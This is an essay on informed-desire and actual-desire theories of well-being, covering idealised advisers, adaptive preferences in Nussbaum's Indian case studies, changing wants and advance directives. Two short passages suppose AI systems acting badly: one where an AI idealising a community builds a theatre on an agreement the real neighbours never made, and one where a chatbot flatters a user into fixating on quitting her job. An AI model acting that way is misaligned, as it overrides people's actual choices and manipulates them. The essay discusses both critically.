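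These arguments show that a perfect adviser is probably impossible, but they are weaker against an imperfect one. Nobody needs to have lived both lives to know that a year of reading in the sun would be better for most people than a year in a punishment cell. When two lives are closer in value, different well-informed versions of the same person might disagree about which is better, and a theorist can then say that neither is better for her. The result is a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of lives unranked. That is a defect only if we have reason to think that every pair has a definite order.

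Another reply is that advisers may make mistakes, since we often take advice from people who lack perfect information. This works well for anyone who treats informed wants as evidence of what is good. It is awkward on the constitutive reading, where informed wants make things good, because an adviser can be mistaken about what is good for the client only if there is some fact about the client's good to be mistaken about. A constitutive theorist can say that the adviser is mistaken only about what a life would be like, and that only wants based on a true picture count, but this again requires a perfect adviser.

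A more promising approach is to require less information. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require complete knowledge, and not to a theory based on what a person would want if she knew everything that *she* is capable of knowing. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. For the client, that might mean a quiet week, a careful read of the contract and a long conversation with someone who does the job.

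Lonnie's case shows a problem with the modest version. If he had fallen ill before anyone understood dehydration, the available information would not have stopped him wanting milk. The theory would then imply that milk was good for him, although it would have made him just as ill. This should trouble someone who wants a definition of well-being, but a prescriber has less reason to worry because she can't act on facts that nobody knows.

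### Whether the client should listen

Even a fully informed version of a person may have no authority over the actual person. Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and that what her fully informed self wants may not. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her fully informed self would need empathy to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them. The woman has no empathy, so she may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want. She can dismiss that version as a different person, much as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self is obsessed with it.

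Whether she can reasonably do this depends on why she wanted advice. Shemmer reports that Rosati accepts that an informed self can have authority if it speaks to the concerns that made the person seek a wider view. Lonnie wants to feel better, and Lonnie-Plus can tell him how. It doesn't matter that Lonnie-Plus knows far more about digestion than Lonnie would ever care to learn. But the woman's adviser has gained both new facts and a concern that the woman lacks, and that concern may produce the advice.

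Shemmer describes a case in which a person's informed self goes through a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require, and then wants the actual person to convert too. The actual person may have no reason to convert, even after hearing of this wish, because it reflects the informed self's new faith and doesn't identify anything the actual person has overlooked.

A person's better-informed self might not wish them well. Heathwood imagines an informed Griffin who finds the actual Griffin's ignorance and poor taste pathetic. The informed Griffin might think that if he were that uncultivated, he would want someone to shoot him, or at least to give him the caviar anyway.

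Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular. Being benevolent towards someone means wanting what is good for her, so the theory would say that a person's good is whatever someone who wants what is good for her would want for her. That is true on any theory and doesn't tell us what her good is. The circularity matters less in practice. The recruiter is trying to find out what would be good for his client, not to define the term, so he can safely imagine an adviser who wishes her well.

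Shemmer proposes a different condition: the adviser must be able to justify the advice to the actual person or, if she couldn't follow the justification, to somebody she has good reason to trust. Otherwise it is an imposition rather than advice. This excludes the convert, who can give no reason that his actual self should accept. It also means that the adviser can recommend only what he could reliably explain. Shemmer argues that the resulting notion therefore falls short of what we ordinarily mean by well-being, because something could be good for a person even if nobody could ever show that to her or to anyone she trusts. The condition is still sensible for a prescriber, who does have to explain her advice.

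### Why correct wants at all?

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why preference theorists idealise wants. It makes sense to keep a watch in working order because there is a right time, and a better watch shows it more reliably. If a watch instead made it whatever time it showed, every reading would be correct and there would be no point in changing the battery. Preference theorists hold that wants make things good in the same way. If they idealise wants anyway because the results are more plausible, Enoch suspects that they already have some other standard of what is good and are adjusting the theory to match it.

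Sobel answers with a careful taste test. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case the toothpaste she used that morning affects how the first one tastes. The person running the test doesn't need a view about which flavour she ought to prefer. The precautions give her an accurate impression of each ice cream, and she then finds out which she likes best. In the same way, someone who wants a thing under a false impression is responding to what she imagines it to be. Better information corrects the impression, and her own response then determines whether the thing is good for her.

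This answer also suggests that an adviser needs to know only enough to understand what the options would be like. Gibbard's diner doesn't need to think about anyone's intestines, because that is no part of what dinner is like for him. But the taste test works because the taster has the same tastes after each spoonful, and Rosati's point was that the same isn't true of lives. Sobel admits that his reply doesn't answer the earlier objections, including his own. By 2009 he nevertheless thought informed-desire accounts were the most plausible available.

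In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch rejected Sobel's defence. He had already allowed that theorists can escape his objection by admitting that they are revising our ordinary idea of value rather than describing it. Sobel replies that this concession greatly weakens the objection, since many of the best-known idealisers, including Brandt and Railton, present their theories as revisions.

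Dorsey argues that both sides have missed that idealisation can play very different roles in a theory. On his view, something is good for a person only if she, as she actually is, values it. Idealisation comes in earlier, when we work out what she values, because her reaction to something she misunderstands may not show that she values the thing itself. Sobel gives the example of someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it, and says that eating it would benefit him. On Dorsey's view, it can benefit him only through something he already values, such as pleasure.

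A third possibility is to leave idealisation out. Lin (2021), in *Philosopher Spotlight*, summarises his argument that theories based on a person's attitudes don't need it. He would instead assess each possible life by the attitudes the person would have while living it. In the life where the man eats pineapple, he likes it, so eating it is good for him in that life, and we don't need to consult an informed self who has already tried it. Lin doesn't accept any purely attitude-based theory, because he thinks almost all of them have implausible implications about newborn babies. But he expects something like desire satisfaction to be one good among several.

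### The cherry pie without an adviser

Heathwood's treatment of the cherry pie, which appeared briefly in the first section, shows how actualism works in detail. Say that the man's longing for the pie has a strength of 7, his desire not to feel sick a strength of 12, and his desire to go on a hike a strength of 5. If he eats the pie, he satisfies the first desire and frustrates the others:

7 − 12 − 5 = −10

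If he leaves it, he frustrates the first and satisfies the others:

−7 + 12 + 5 = 10

Leaving the pie is 20 points better for him, even if he would still crave it after learning about his allergy, as some people do.

Many readers will hesitate to say that eating the pie is good for him even in itself. Heathwood offers a test, using the similar case of a thirsty man who drinks from a river without knowing that it is polluted. The test compares two short stretches of the man's life, one in which he drinks and one in which he stays thirsty, both ending before the illness could begin. The stretch in which he drinks is surely better, because he wanted water badly, got it and enjoyed it. Drinking is a bad idea because of the illness that follows, which the theory counts separately.

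The same reasoning covers people who know the facts and want the wrong thing anyway. Heathwood describes a man who needs a dentist to drill his tooth and knows that going would be in his long-term interest, but still doesn't want to go. More information won't change his mind, so an idealiser has to require something besides information, such as strength of will. An actualist can say that avoiding the dentist will satisfy one desire now but frustrate many others later, when the man has toothache and can't eat the foods he likes.

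### What each view tells a prescriber to do

A doctor visiting Lonnie at his hotel would bring him water whether she idealises his preferences or relies on his actual ones. If she idealises, she tells him he is dehydrated and asks what he would like to drink now. His answer is a small sample of what Lonnie-Plus would say. If she is an actualist, she finds out what else he wants, such as to stop feeling sick and to catch the morning train, and works out which drink will satisfy more of those desires.

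The views differ about what is good for someone when learning a fact would change what she wants, but the fact makes no other difference to her. Marta loves a certain kind of sausage. It is safe to eat, but if she knew how the factory made it, she would never want it again. She has no general opinions about how people should make food, and she will never find out. Her case is in the table.

| Case | What the informed self would want for herself or himself | What the informed self would want for the actual person | Actual desires, added up |
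|---|---|---|---|
| Milk for Lonnie | Not good for him | Not good for him | Good in itself, bad overall |
| Pie for the man with the allergy | Not good, if the craving would fade | Not good for him | Good in itself, bad overall |
| Caviar for Griffin | Good for him | Probably not good for him yet | Not good if he doesn't want it |
| The sausage for Marta | Not good for her | Depends on whether the informed Marta minds her not knowing | Good for her |

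The disagreement affects what a prescriber should tell Marta. For the simplest idealiser, telling her is a way to find out whether the sausage is good for her. For an actualist, telling her would take away something she enjoys and give her nothing in return, unless she also wants to know the truth about what she eats. Many people do want to know, and an actualist has to count that desire. Even so, actualism sometimes gives a prescriber a reason to leave a client ignorant for the client's own good. The prescriber may still think this wrong, since a theory of well-being doesn't determine how honest she should be.

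An idealiser, by contrast, may be tempted to dismiss something that a client enjoys every day because the client would not want it if she knew more. That seems too harsh in Marta's case, but it seems right when the hidden fact concerns something the person already cares about, as when a man treasures a friendship without knowing that his friend despises him. An actualist can agree about the friendship, because the man wants a friend who likes him and doesn't have one. Actualists can therefore handle many apparent cases of ignorance by looking more closely at what the person wants, and a prescriber should usually try actualism first.

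### Idealising a whole population

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed idealising the wishes of humanity as a whole. He wanted to give a powerful AI a goal without writing down everything people value, a task he considered hopeless for reasons he gave in a later essay on wishes. The AI would instead predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" (quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*) and had matured further together. It would then look for wishes that these idealised people converged on.

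An older encyclopedia entry from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, introduces the idea with an example. Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, but you know the diamond is in box B, so handing him box A wouldn't help him. Fred decided to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, was to have box B.

This example is easy because Fred's aim stays the same and only his belief about the boxes changes, as with Ron's medicines in the first section. Thinking faster, or becoming more like the person he wishes he were, could change his aim. Yudkowsky was aware of this, and used the term "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. Fred's wish for box B has almost no distance, since he would agree as soon as you told him where the diamond was. Yudkowsky also used "spread" for how unpredictable the extrapolation is, and "muddle"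 for how far it contradicts itself.

Extrapolating many people together raises a problem that doesn't arise for Fred. Ten neighbours might all want a clean lake on reflection, but split evenly over whether to build a theatre beside it. If the AI idealises each of them alone and then looks for agreement, it should clean the lake and leave the theatre to them. But under the proposal, the AI must also work out what they would want if they had matured further together. After an imaginary century of conversation they might all want the theatre, perhaps because the arguments for it were better or because its supporters were more persuasive. An AI that built it would be acting on an agreement the actual neighbours never made, and half of them might object.

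### Different routes to different answers

Railton had seen a related difficulty for a single person. We can often say how one new fact would change what someone wants. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. Railton suggested that we might work our way to Lonnie-Plus by adding facts a few at a time. He acknowledged that this works only if the order doesn't affect the final result, which he called "a big 'if'".

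A small model shows how the order could matter. The recruiter's client starts with no leaning between her two jobs. One friend's story about how a high salary changed her life would move the client 4 points towards the better-paid job. Another friend's story about exhaustion would move her 4 points the other way. But she gives only half weight to a story that conflicts with the way she is already leaning. If she hears about the salary first, she ends up favouring the better-paid job:

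4 − ½(4) = 2

If she hears about the exhaustion first, she ends up favouring the other job:

−4 + ½(4) = −2

She has heard the same two stories in both cases, and both are true.

An idealiser can answer this model by saying that a rational person would give the second story its full weight, but the general problem remains. Railton's adviser is rational only in reasoning well about means and ends, which doesn't determine how strongly a true story should affect what someone wants for its own sake. The theorist needs a further rule, and reasonable rules can conflict. Harsanyi wanted people to be calm when they formed their true preferences, while Brandt wanted them to picture the facts as vividly as possible.

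A man's father abandoned him as a child and is now dying. A visit seems pointless to the man when he thinks about it calmly, but he wants to go when he vividly pictures the hospital room. His calm judgement leaves out how the visit would feel, and his vivid one may leave out the forty years before it. If we let him decide which state of mind to trust, his answer could depend on the state he is in when we ask. Asking what his idealised self would say doesn't help, because we would first have to decide how to idealise him.

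On a constitutive theory, it may be that neither choice is better for him until he makes it. A friend advising him should at least not pick one state of mind and announce what he would "really" want. Other wants depend much less on how the person is informed or on his state of mind. Lonnie will give up the milk however we inform him, whether he is calm or vividly picturing his stomach. When every reasonable way of informing someone leads to the same answer, a friend or doctor can be confident in it without deciding which way is best.

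### How far to go

A prescriber should idealise far enough to correct what the client would recognise as mistakes. The recruiter can begin with facts about how his client can get what she wants. If she thinks the new office is twenty minutes away, but the first train leaves after her shift starts, he should tell her. Next he can help her understand what the job would be like by introducing her to one person who enjoys it and one who left. The order in which she heard about the jobs may sway her, so afterwards he can ask her to make the best case she can for each, starting with the one she heard about first.

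Then he should ask her again what she wants, and generally stop there. He may suspect that more experience would change her mind, but the further he looks beyond what she can learn now, the more he has to guess what she would come to want. He can share his guess, for example by telling her that people who take this job often come to care more about free evenings than they expected, and she can decide how much weight to give it.

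When someone judges what another person would want with better information, one sign that he has gone too far is that he can't name the fact she is missing. If he thinks she would choose the quieter job "if she really understood", he should be able to say what she hasn't understood. Another sign is that he blames some deeper ignorance when she hears the fact, explains it back to him correctly and still disagrees. No answer of hers could then count against his view, so he is no longer using her wants as a guide.

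He should also be suspicious of his advice if it would suit her only after her tastes or character had changed. He might be right that she would love the cello after five years of lessons and would then regret working through her evenings. That is a good reason to suggest a first lesson, but a poor reason to tell her employer that she doesn't want the job.

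## Wants shaped by hardship, pressure or persuasion

Learning a fact changes what someone wants only if the want depended on not knowing it. Suppose the recruiter's client has applied for promotion three times without success and now says that senior jobs aren't worth having. He can tell her what they pay, what the hours are and how the people who do them feel about their work. She may believe him and still not want one, because disappointment has changed how much she cares about these things. If she would accept a senior job as soon as she was offered one, her present lack of interest is a poor guide to what would be good for her. Philosophers call a want that has adjusted to poor options an adaptive preference.

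### Sour grapes and character planning

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster points out in *Sour grapes* that it would be hard to justify giving the grapes to somebody else by saying that the fox doesn't want them, since he stopped wanting them only because he expected to get none.

Elster thinks this kind of change happens without the fox noticing. Wanting many things that are out of reach is painful, and something like a drive relieves the pain by making them seem less desirable. A person can also change her wants on purpose. She notices that she is frustrated, works out why, and tries to want what she can have, as Stoic and Buddhist philosophers recommend. Elster calls this character planning and generally approves of it.

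Unconscious adjustment and character planning can also differ in their results. Elster imagines a man in an imperfect marriage, who can either dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him or learn to appreciate the one who accepted him. Unconscious adjustment usually takes the first form and character planning the second. Unconscious adjustment also tends to go too far, so that people end up wanting less than they could get. But these are only tendencies, and Elster says that in general we can tell the two apart only by finding out how the want arose.

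Both differ from wishful thinking, which changes what a person believes about their situation. Someone who misses a promotion may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, or that the top job isn't worth having. Finding out what his superiors thought could correct the first idea, but the second may involve no mistake about the facts.

People also change their minds because they have learned something. The economist Amartya Sen argued that a farm labourer's reluctance to move to the city may not last once he has moved, so it may be a poor guide to how well city life would suit him. Elster asks what would happen if the labourer went back to the farm. If he still prefers the city, he has probably learned what city life is like. If his preference switches every time he moves, he is just adapting to wherever he is. The test isn't conclusive, since an addiction can also outlast the circumstances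 that produced it.

### Two women's lives, and a village without clean water

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum made adaptive preferences central to debates about poverty. Both developed the capability approach, which assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster's notion covers only unconscious reactions to frustration, though people can adapt in other ways. In the broader sense, people have adapted if they are more satisfied than their circumstances warrant.

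*Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (Baber, 2017) re-examines Nussbaum's best-known examples, which come from India. In Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to question it. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government.

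Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted them. Nussbaum reports that Jayamma didn't protest or waste energy getting upset, because she knew that this was how things were and would be.

Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her, believing that she would be homeless without him. When she finally left, her family took her in, contrary to custom. Nussbaum (2012) reports that she then earned a little by making eyeholes for the hooks on sari tops, and that her brothers lent her the money for a machine that rolls the edges of saris. She disliked depending on them, because they had wives and children and could have stopped helping at any time. SEWA, an organisation for self-employed women, helped her get a bank loan, and she paid her brothers back. By the time of Nussbaum's account, she had repaid most of the bank loan too and could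 join SEWA's literacy classes.

### Why did Vasanti stay?

On one account, the problem with wants like Vasanti's is that they are not autonomous. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) understands autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. He agrees with Elster that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy, but thinks Elster never explained why. Colburn's explanation is that these preferences result from covert influence, which is influence that would no longer explain the want once the person became aware of it. For example, the fox can't knowingly reject the grapes as sour only because they are out of reach. Colburn argues that unconscious formation alone can't be the explanation, because hunger and tiredness also form unconsciously, and nobody thinks that eating when hungry is a failure of autonomy.

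Whether the influence on Vasanti was covert depends on how she would have explained staying at the time. If she had said that she had nowhere else to sleep, an observer would have given the same explanation, and nothing was covert. If she had come to believe that a decent wife never leaves, and believed it only because she couldn't leave, the influence was covert. The diagnosis may therefore fit some women in her position. But by this test, nothing is wrong with the wants of a woman who sees her situation clearly and puts up with the beatings, even though something is obviously wrong with her life.

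Another diagnosis is that what the woman wants is bad for her. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader tries to help development workers decide when to intervene. She argues that they should treat deprived people as agents making reasonable choices within narrow limits, rather than question their autonomy, and should locate the problem in preferences that don't lead to a flourishing life. Khader calls her approach deliberative perfectionism. Perfectionists hold that some things are part of a good life whether or not a person wants them.

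This gives the right answer about the beatings without guesswork about Vasanti's mind, and it explains why someone should help her even if she never complains. But it requires an account of flourishing that isn't based on her own wants, so a preference theorist can't accept it as it stands. It also doesn't show that she should have left, because sleeping in the street might have been worse for her than the beatings.

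Baber argues that Vasanti made a sensible choice among poor options. Vasanti preferred a home without beatings to one with occasional beatings, and preferred either to life on the street. She thought only the last two were available and chose the better of them, so she never had a distorted preference for abuse. Baber compares this to her own choice not to teach summer school. Turning down the extra pay doesn't show that she dislikes money, because she can't have it without the work.

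*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a mother who cannot feed her daughter and believes the girl will survive only if she marries a man with a steady income. Khader's classification treats forced trade-offs like this as a type of adaptive preference. The paper instead reserves the term for psychological traits. The distinction makes a large practical difference because the mother needs food, which discussing her values won't provide.

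Baber's account fits Vasanti's behaviour better than the other accounts do, because Vasanti took the better option once she learned it existed. Baber contrasts her with the bank employees whom robbers held hostage in Stockholm in 1973. The hostages became attached to their captors, rejected help from officials and, after being freed, defended the robbers. One of them said that in such a situation "all your values, the morals you have, change in some way". Nussbaum reports no such change in the women she met.

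However, Baber defines a preference as what someone would choose after careful thought with all the relevant information, so if a woman accepts a new option, it is easy to say that she preferred it all along, even if she formed the preference last week. Only a refusal would count against this, and some women do refuse. *When Microcredit Doesn’t Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still prefer a subordinate position after receiving small loans meant to make them more independent. It argues that neither Nussbaum nor Baber explains these cases well, and turns to recognition theory, which emphasises people's need for acknowledgement from others. A woman might turn down independence because she would lose her neighbours' respect. Baber could reply that respect is one of the things she is weighing, and that her choice is as sensible as Vasanti's. That may be true, but a development worker who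 had offered her only money would still have misunderstood what she stood to lose.

### When better options make people less content

According to Nussbaum, the women in Andhra Pradesh became much more discontented after the programme. An official who judged the programme by the women's satisfaction might have cancelled it. Elster describes a similar finding from the American armed forces, where frustration about promotion was greatest in the branches where promotion was most likely. Good prospects may have created excessive hopes. Elster suggests another explanation, that people stopped suppressing their ambitions once promotion became common and reasonably fair.

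He develops the point with a story about the Industrial Revolution. We can add invented numbers for how satisfied people would be in each situation, first with the wants they had as villagers and then with the wants they acquired in a factory town.

| Situation | With village wants | With factory-town wants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Village | 10 | 3 |
| Factory town | 7 | 8 |
| Richer factory town | 6 | 12 |

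The villagers start with 10 points of satisfaction. After they move, their wants change and they have 8. They wouldn't go back, because village life would now give them only 3, but they can imagine a richer town that would give them 12. If we only count satisfaction, the move was a mistake, because it lowered their satisfaction by 2 points.

Elster finds this unacceptable. He thinks greater autonomy must sometimes be worth a loss of satisfaction, since otherwise we could solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers. Baber, by contrast, values autonomy only as a means of satisfying preferences, but she still thinks the women were badly off before they complained. On her view a preference is a disposition to choose, so it can remain after the craving has gone. She says that on her own diet she no longer yearns for cheese and walks past it in the supermarket, but a convincing low-calorie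 Stilton would still make her better off.

Her answer is harder to reconcile with the view, discussed earlier, that only wants involving genuine attraction count. If a woman has lost all interest in clean water, getting it satisfies no such want, at least until she has tasted it.

### Can an adapted want be worth keeping?

Most people's wants have adapted to their circumstances. A man who failed to get into veterinary school may have become a devoted gardener, and it would be odd to tell him that gardening does him no good because he once had other plans. A defender of adaptive preferences can say that many of them are rational, and that a want is worth pursuing if the person would endorse it on reflection, whatever its origin. By this test, the gardener's want can still be worth pursuing, and the client may drop her contempt for senior jobs if she realises on reflection that she feels it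 only because she was hurt.

Reflection may not correct a distorted want, because whatever distorted the want may also have distorted the reflection. Colburn takes an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman of a woman raised to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be rid of such disobedient wants. If we ask her to reflect, she will side with obedience, although her reluctance to wash up seems more truly her own. Giving her more information wouldn't obviously help, because she may already know all the relevant facts.

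Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that it is a mistake to replace adapted attitudes with the ones a person would have under ideal conditions, whether of autonomy or anything else. He thinks a theory based on people's actual attitudes can explain why a person's well-being should not be limited to fulfilling their adapted wants.

There are at least two ways to fill this in. The first, already used for the cherry pie, is to look for other wants that the person's situation frustrates. The women in Andhra Pradesh presumably wanted their children not to fall ill, and dirty water frustrated that want every week, even if they had given up wanting a tap. The second is to compare whole lives, as Lin does for the man who has never tried pineapple. If Vasanti would have more of what she wants in a life where she runs her own business, that life is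 better for her, even if she doesn't yet want it. The first method stops working when someone has given up wanting almost everything. The second can be abused, because it seems to favour giving people whatever wants are easiest to satisfy.

### Adjustment and resignation

Suppose a keen climber loses the use of her legs. Two years later she sings in a choir three evenings a week and says she is happy. Another climber with the same injury stays at home and says he never cared much for going out. Both have adapted, but he may be resigned and she probably isn't. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued against treating disabled people's preferences as merely adaptive.

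Elster tentatively proposes, as a formal test, that losing an option should never completely reverse a person's ranking of two others. When the fox gives up on grapes, he should not start preferring strawberries to raspberries if he used to prefer raspberries. Elster imagines a civilian who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside, he wants to be a guard more than anything, even freedom, and ranks being a prisoner last. This reversal shows that something has gone wrong with his wants.

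The test is too strict for the singer. Before the injury she would have chosen climbing over choir practice. If she now loves singing more than she ever loved climbing, she has reversed that ranking and fails the test, though she may just have discovered that she likes singing. It is better to look at how each of them talks about their life. She can explain what is good about the choir without running down climbing, while he talks mostly about how tiresome pubs and cinemas are. Suppose a friend finds him a cinema with level access and offers to drive. If he goes and enjoys himself, he was probably resigned to staying at home, but if he goes several times and is bored, he may simply like being there.

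It also helps to find out what else the person wants. Elster points out that someone who still wants plenty of things she can't have is less likely to have adjusted all her wants to what she can get. If the singer still misses the mountains and complains about the broken lift at the station, that is a reason to believe her when she says she loves the choir.

### Taking disadvantaged people at their word

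Observers can use the idea of an adaptive preference as an excuse not to listen. If a woman says she is content, they can decide that hardship has distorted her wants, and then nothing she says will change their minds. Baber accuses Nussbaum of something like this for claiming that Jayamma had no sense of herself as a person with rights. Baber thinks this claim is highly speculative and that Nussbaum never discussed the question with Jayamma. Jayamma had seen what happened to women like her and reasonably concluded that protest would be a waste of effort. Observers who grew up believing that hard work can achieve almost anything may mistake such realism for psychological damage.

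Alison Jaggar argues that Okin and Nussbaum show a related bias when they write about injustice to women in poor countries. In her view, they unintentionally suggest that local tradition is the main source of harm to these women, that Western countries' actions play no part in shaping those traditions, that Western cultures treat women more justly, and that Western theorists should expose injustice in other cultures. An adviser who starts from those assumptions will tend to blame a woman's upbringing for problems caused by her wages.

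Survey answers also need careful interpretation. In one international survey that Baber cites, 96% of women in Rwanda said that a husband can be justified in beating his wife. Baber suspects that many of the women in such surveys were reporting what local custom permits, not what they thought right or wanted for themselves. In Nigeria, the share of women who accepted wife-beating fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013, and in Benin from 39% to 10% over a similar period. Other research found that secondary education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting the practice. Baber's explanation is that women with more education and money know more about how people live elsewhere, and so can distinguish what is customary from what is right. The figures are consistent with that explanation, but also with a real change in what the women valued.

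### Advertising, indoctrination and chatbots

Elster thinks that oppressed people come to be content with little mainly because constant frustration would be unbearable. Their rulers benefit, but he doubts that this shows the rulers caused the contentment, and he thinks rulers who deliberately tried to produce it would probably fail. In manipulation, by contrast, somebody else sets out to change what a person wants.

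Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. In the interval, people in the audience want ice cream and think it is because ice cream is nice. Telling them about its price and sugar content would not address the real cause. Ordinary advertising can work in a similar way. Crisp describes a woman who buys a brand of cosmetics, Pongo Peach, because its advertisements have linked it in her mind with adventure. If they openly told her to buy the brand because she was adventurous, she would laugh at them. Indoctrination can have a deeper effect. When a cult has brainwashed someone, her own account of seeing the light does nothing to explain why she joined.

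Learning about the influence need not remove the want. A man who discovers what the cinema did might still want an ice cream, because he is hot and likes raspberry ripple. Colburn would say that the explanation of his want has changed, and that he now has reasons of his own. Or he might reject the want but still feel it as an unwelcome craving. Either way, telling him both tests the want and gives him a chance to decide whether to keep it.

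The same test applies to wants shaped by software. Suppose a video site recommends whatever keeps a viewer watching, and after a year of increasingly extreme fitness videos he wants a body he would once have thought absurd. Or a chatbot praises a user's plan to leave her job each time she mentions it, until she can think of nothing else. Every fact they have seen may be true. If the chatbot persuaded her with a good argument, she could know exactly how it had done so and still be persuaded, but if it persuaded her with flattery, the effect would probably weaken once she noticed.

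Dismissing a want just because somebody encouraged it would be unfair, since teachers and friends encourage wants all the time. An observer who suspects manipulation should be able to name the influence and explain why it would stop working if the person saw it. Otherwise he is like the adviser who says a client would agree with him if she really understood.

### Checking a want that may be distorted

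The recruiter can begin by giving his client a real chance at a senior job. An interview would be a start, and a month covering for a manager on leave would be better. She must also be free to say no. Elster observes that if someone wants to do something and knows she is free to do it or not, a lack of alternatives can't be what made her want it. The recruiter shouldn't read much into an immediate refusal, because people who have often been disappointed are understandably slow to believe in new opportunities.

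Next he should remove whatever pressure he can. If her manager keeps telling her that she isn't leadership material, the recruiter should talk to her away from the office, preferably after a holiday. A friend of the woman with the chatbot might suggest that she stop using it for two weeks and discuss the plan with someone who has no reason to please her. In a case like Vasanti's, an adviser should never ask the woman what she wants while her husband is in the room.

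Then he can tell her how he thinks the want arose, as a suggestion she is free to reject. He might say, "You used to want these jobs, and you stopped after the third rejection. Do you think the two are connected?" She may say that they are, and that she would still love to run a team. Or she may say that the rejections gave her time to notice how little her managers enjoyed their work. That reason is her own, and it could be a good one even if disappointment first led her to look for it.

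After a few weeks he should ask again. If she has had a fair chance at a senior job, nobody is pressing her, and she knows how her view may have formed but still holds it, he should believe her. If he can't widen her options, he should be less confident in her answer and not treat her contentment as a reason to stop looking for better ones. The most useful thing anyone could have told Vasanti was that her family would take her back.

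## Wants that change over time

A want can be well informed and free of pressure and still not last. In a passage that Heathwood quotes, Richard Brandt called this the fundamental difficulty for theories based on desire. A person may want something now that she did not want in the past, and once it has happened she may wish it hadn't. A prescriber therefore has to decide how much weight to give a client's past, present and future wants.

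### The skydiving birthday

Heathwood describes someone who wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but comes to dread it as the day approaches. If he will never regret missing it, staying on the ground seems better for him, however long and strongly he wanted to jump. This suggests that past desires don't count at all.

But people follow the wishes of the dead about their remains. If they do so for the dead person's benefit, which Heathwood thinks is not obvious, some past desires must count. Derek Parfit responded by setting aside only desires that are conditional on their own persistence, meaning those a person wants satisfied only if he still has them when the time comes. At thirty, the skydiver would presumably not have wanted anyone to push him out of a plane if he had come to dread jumping. A wish to be buried beside one's husband is different, because nobody expects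 to still have that wish after death.

Parfit's own youth raises a problem for this rule. When he was young, he most wanted to be a poet, whether or not he would still want it later, but he lost the desire. Few people would say he owed it to his younger self to write poems. Brandt thought it would be strange to decide anything by what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, thinks this goes too far. He describes Roshni, whose grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her, and hoped she would go to university. Roshni may let that hope settle a close decision, even though her grandmother has died. Similarly, if the skydiver went without holidays for years to pay for his training, he might give some weight to what his younger self wanted.

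R. M. Hare proposed counting only a person's desires about the time at which he has them. This gives the right answer if the skydiver has no regrets, but it ignores any regrets he has, since they concern an earlier day. Heathwood suggests that years of regret might make it worth forcing himself to jump. That suggests counting desires about the present and the past, but not the future. Heathwood finds this asymmetry surprising but offers an explanation. A person can often be aware that a desire about the present or the past is satisfied, but he can't experience the satisfaction of a desire about the future while he has it.

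Suppose the man's desire to jump has a strength of 4 in each of the ten years before his birthday, and on the day he dreads jumping with a strength of 9. In one version he never thinks about it again, and in the other he has a desire of strength 2, in each of the next ten years, to have jumped. If we add the strengths of his desires to jump or to have jumped and subtract the strength of his dread, a positive total favours jumping.

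| Rule | No regrets | Ten years of regret | Does a burial wish count? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Count all desires | 40 − 9 = 31 | 40 − 9 + 20 = 51 | Yes |
| Count only desires about the present (Hare) | −9 | −9 | No |
| Leave out desires conditional on their own persistence (Parfit) | −9 | −9 + 20 = 11 | Yes |
| Count present desires and later desires about the past | −9 | −9 + 20 = 11 | No |

These totals assume that a desire counts for more the longer a person has it, which theorists dispute. Without that assumption, the regret would count only once, and the last two rules would give −7. Despite the poems example, Parfit's rule has a practical advantage, because a prescriber can ask a client who still has a want whether she would like it to bind her if she changed her mind.

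### A contented patient and her earlier directive

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order, and seemed unable to remember people's names. Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo had signed an advance directive, a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Carter (2022) uses the case in *Advance Directives* to examine whether doctors should follow such documents. Suppose Margo now has pneumonia that a course of tablets would cure.

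Margo's directive doesn't count towards her good on Hare's rule, because it expressed a desire about a later time, but it does on Parfit's, because she meant it to apply after she had stopped wanting it. Later regrets can't settle the matter, since she will probably never again be able to consider the question.

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, asks why we respect people's decisions at all. One answer, which he calls the evidentiary view, is that people usually know their own interests best. On this view, an advance directive written before dementia carries little weight, because people are poor judges of circumstances they have never encountered. Dworkin rejects this view because we also respect decisions that people know are bad for them, such as a patient's decision to give up treatment so that someone else can have it. He prefers the integrity view, which says we respect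 people's decisions because autonomy lets them shape their lives by their own character and convictions. A person with serious dementia can no longer do this, so the decision she made while she could should stand, a principle Dworkin calls precedent autonomy.

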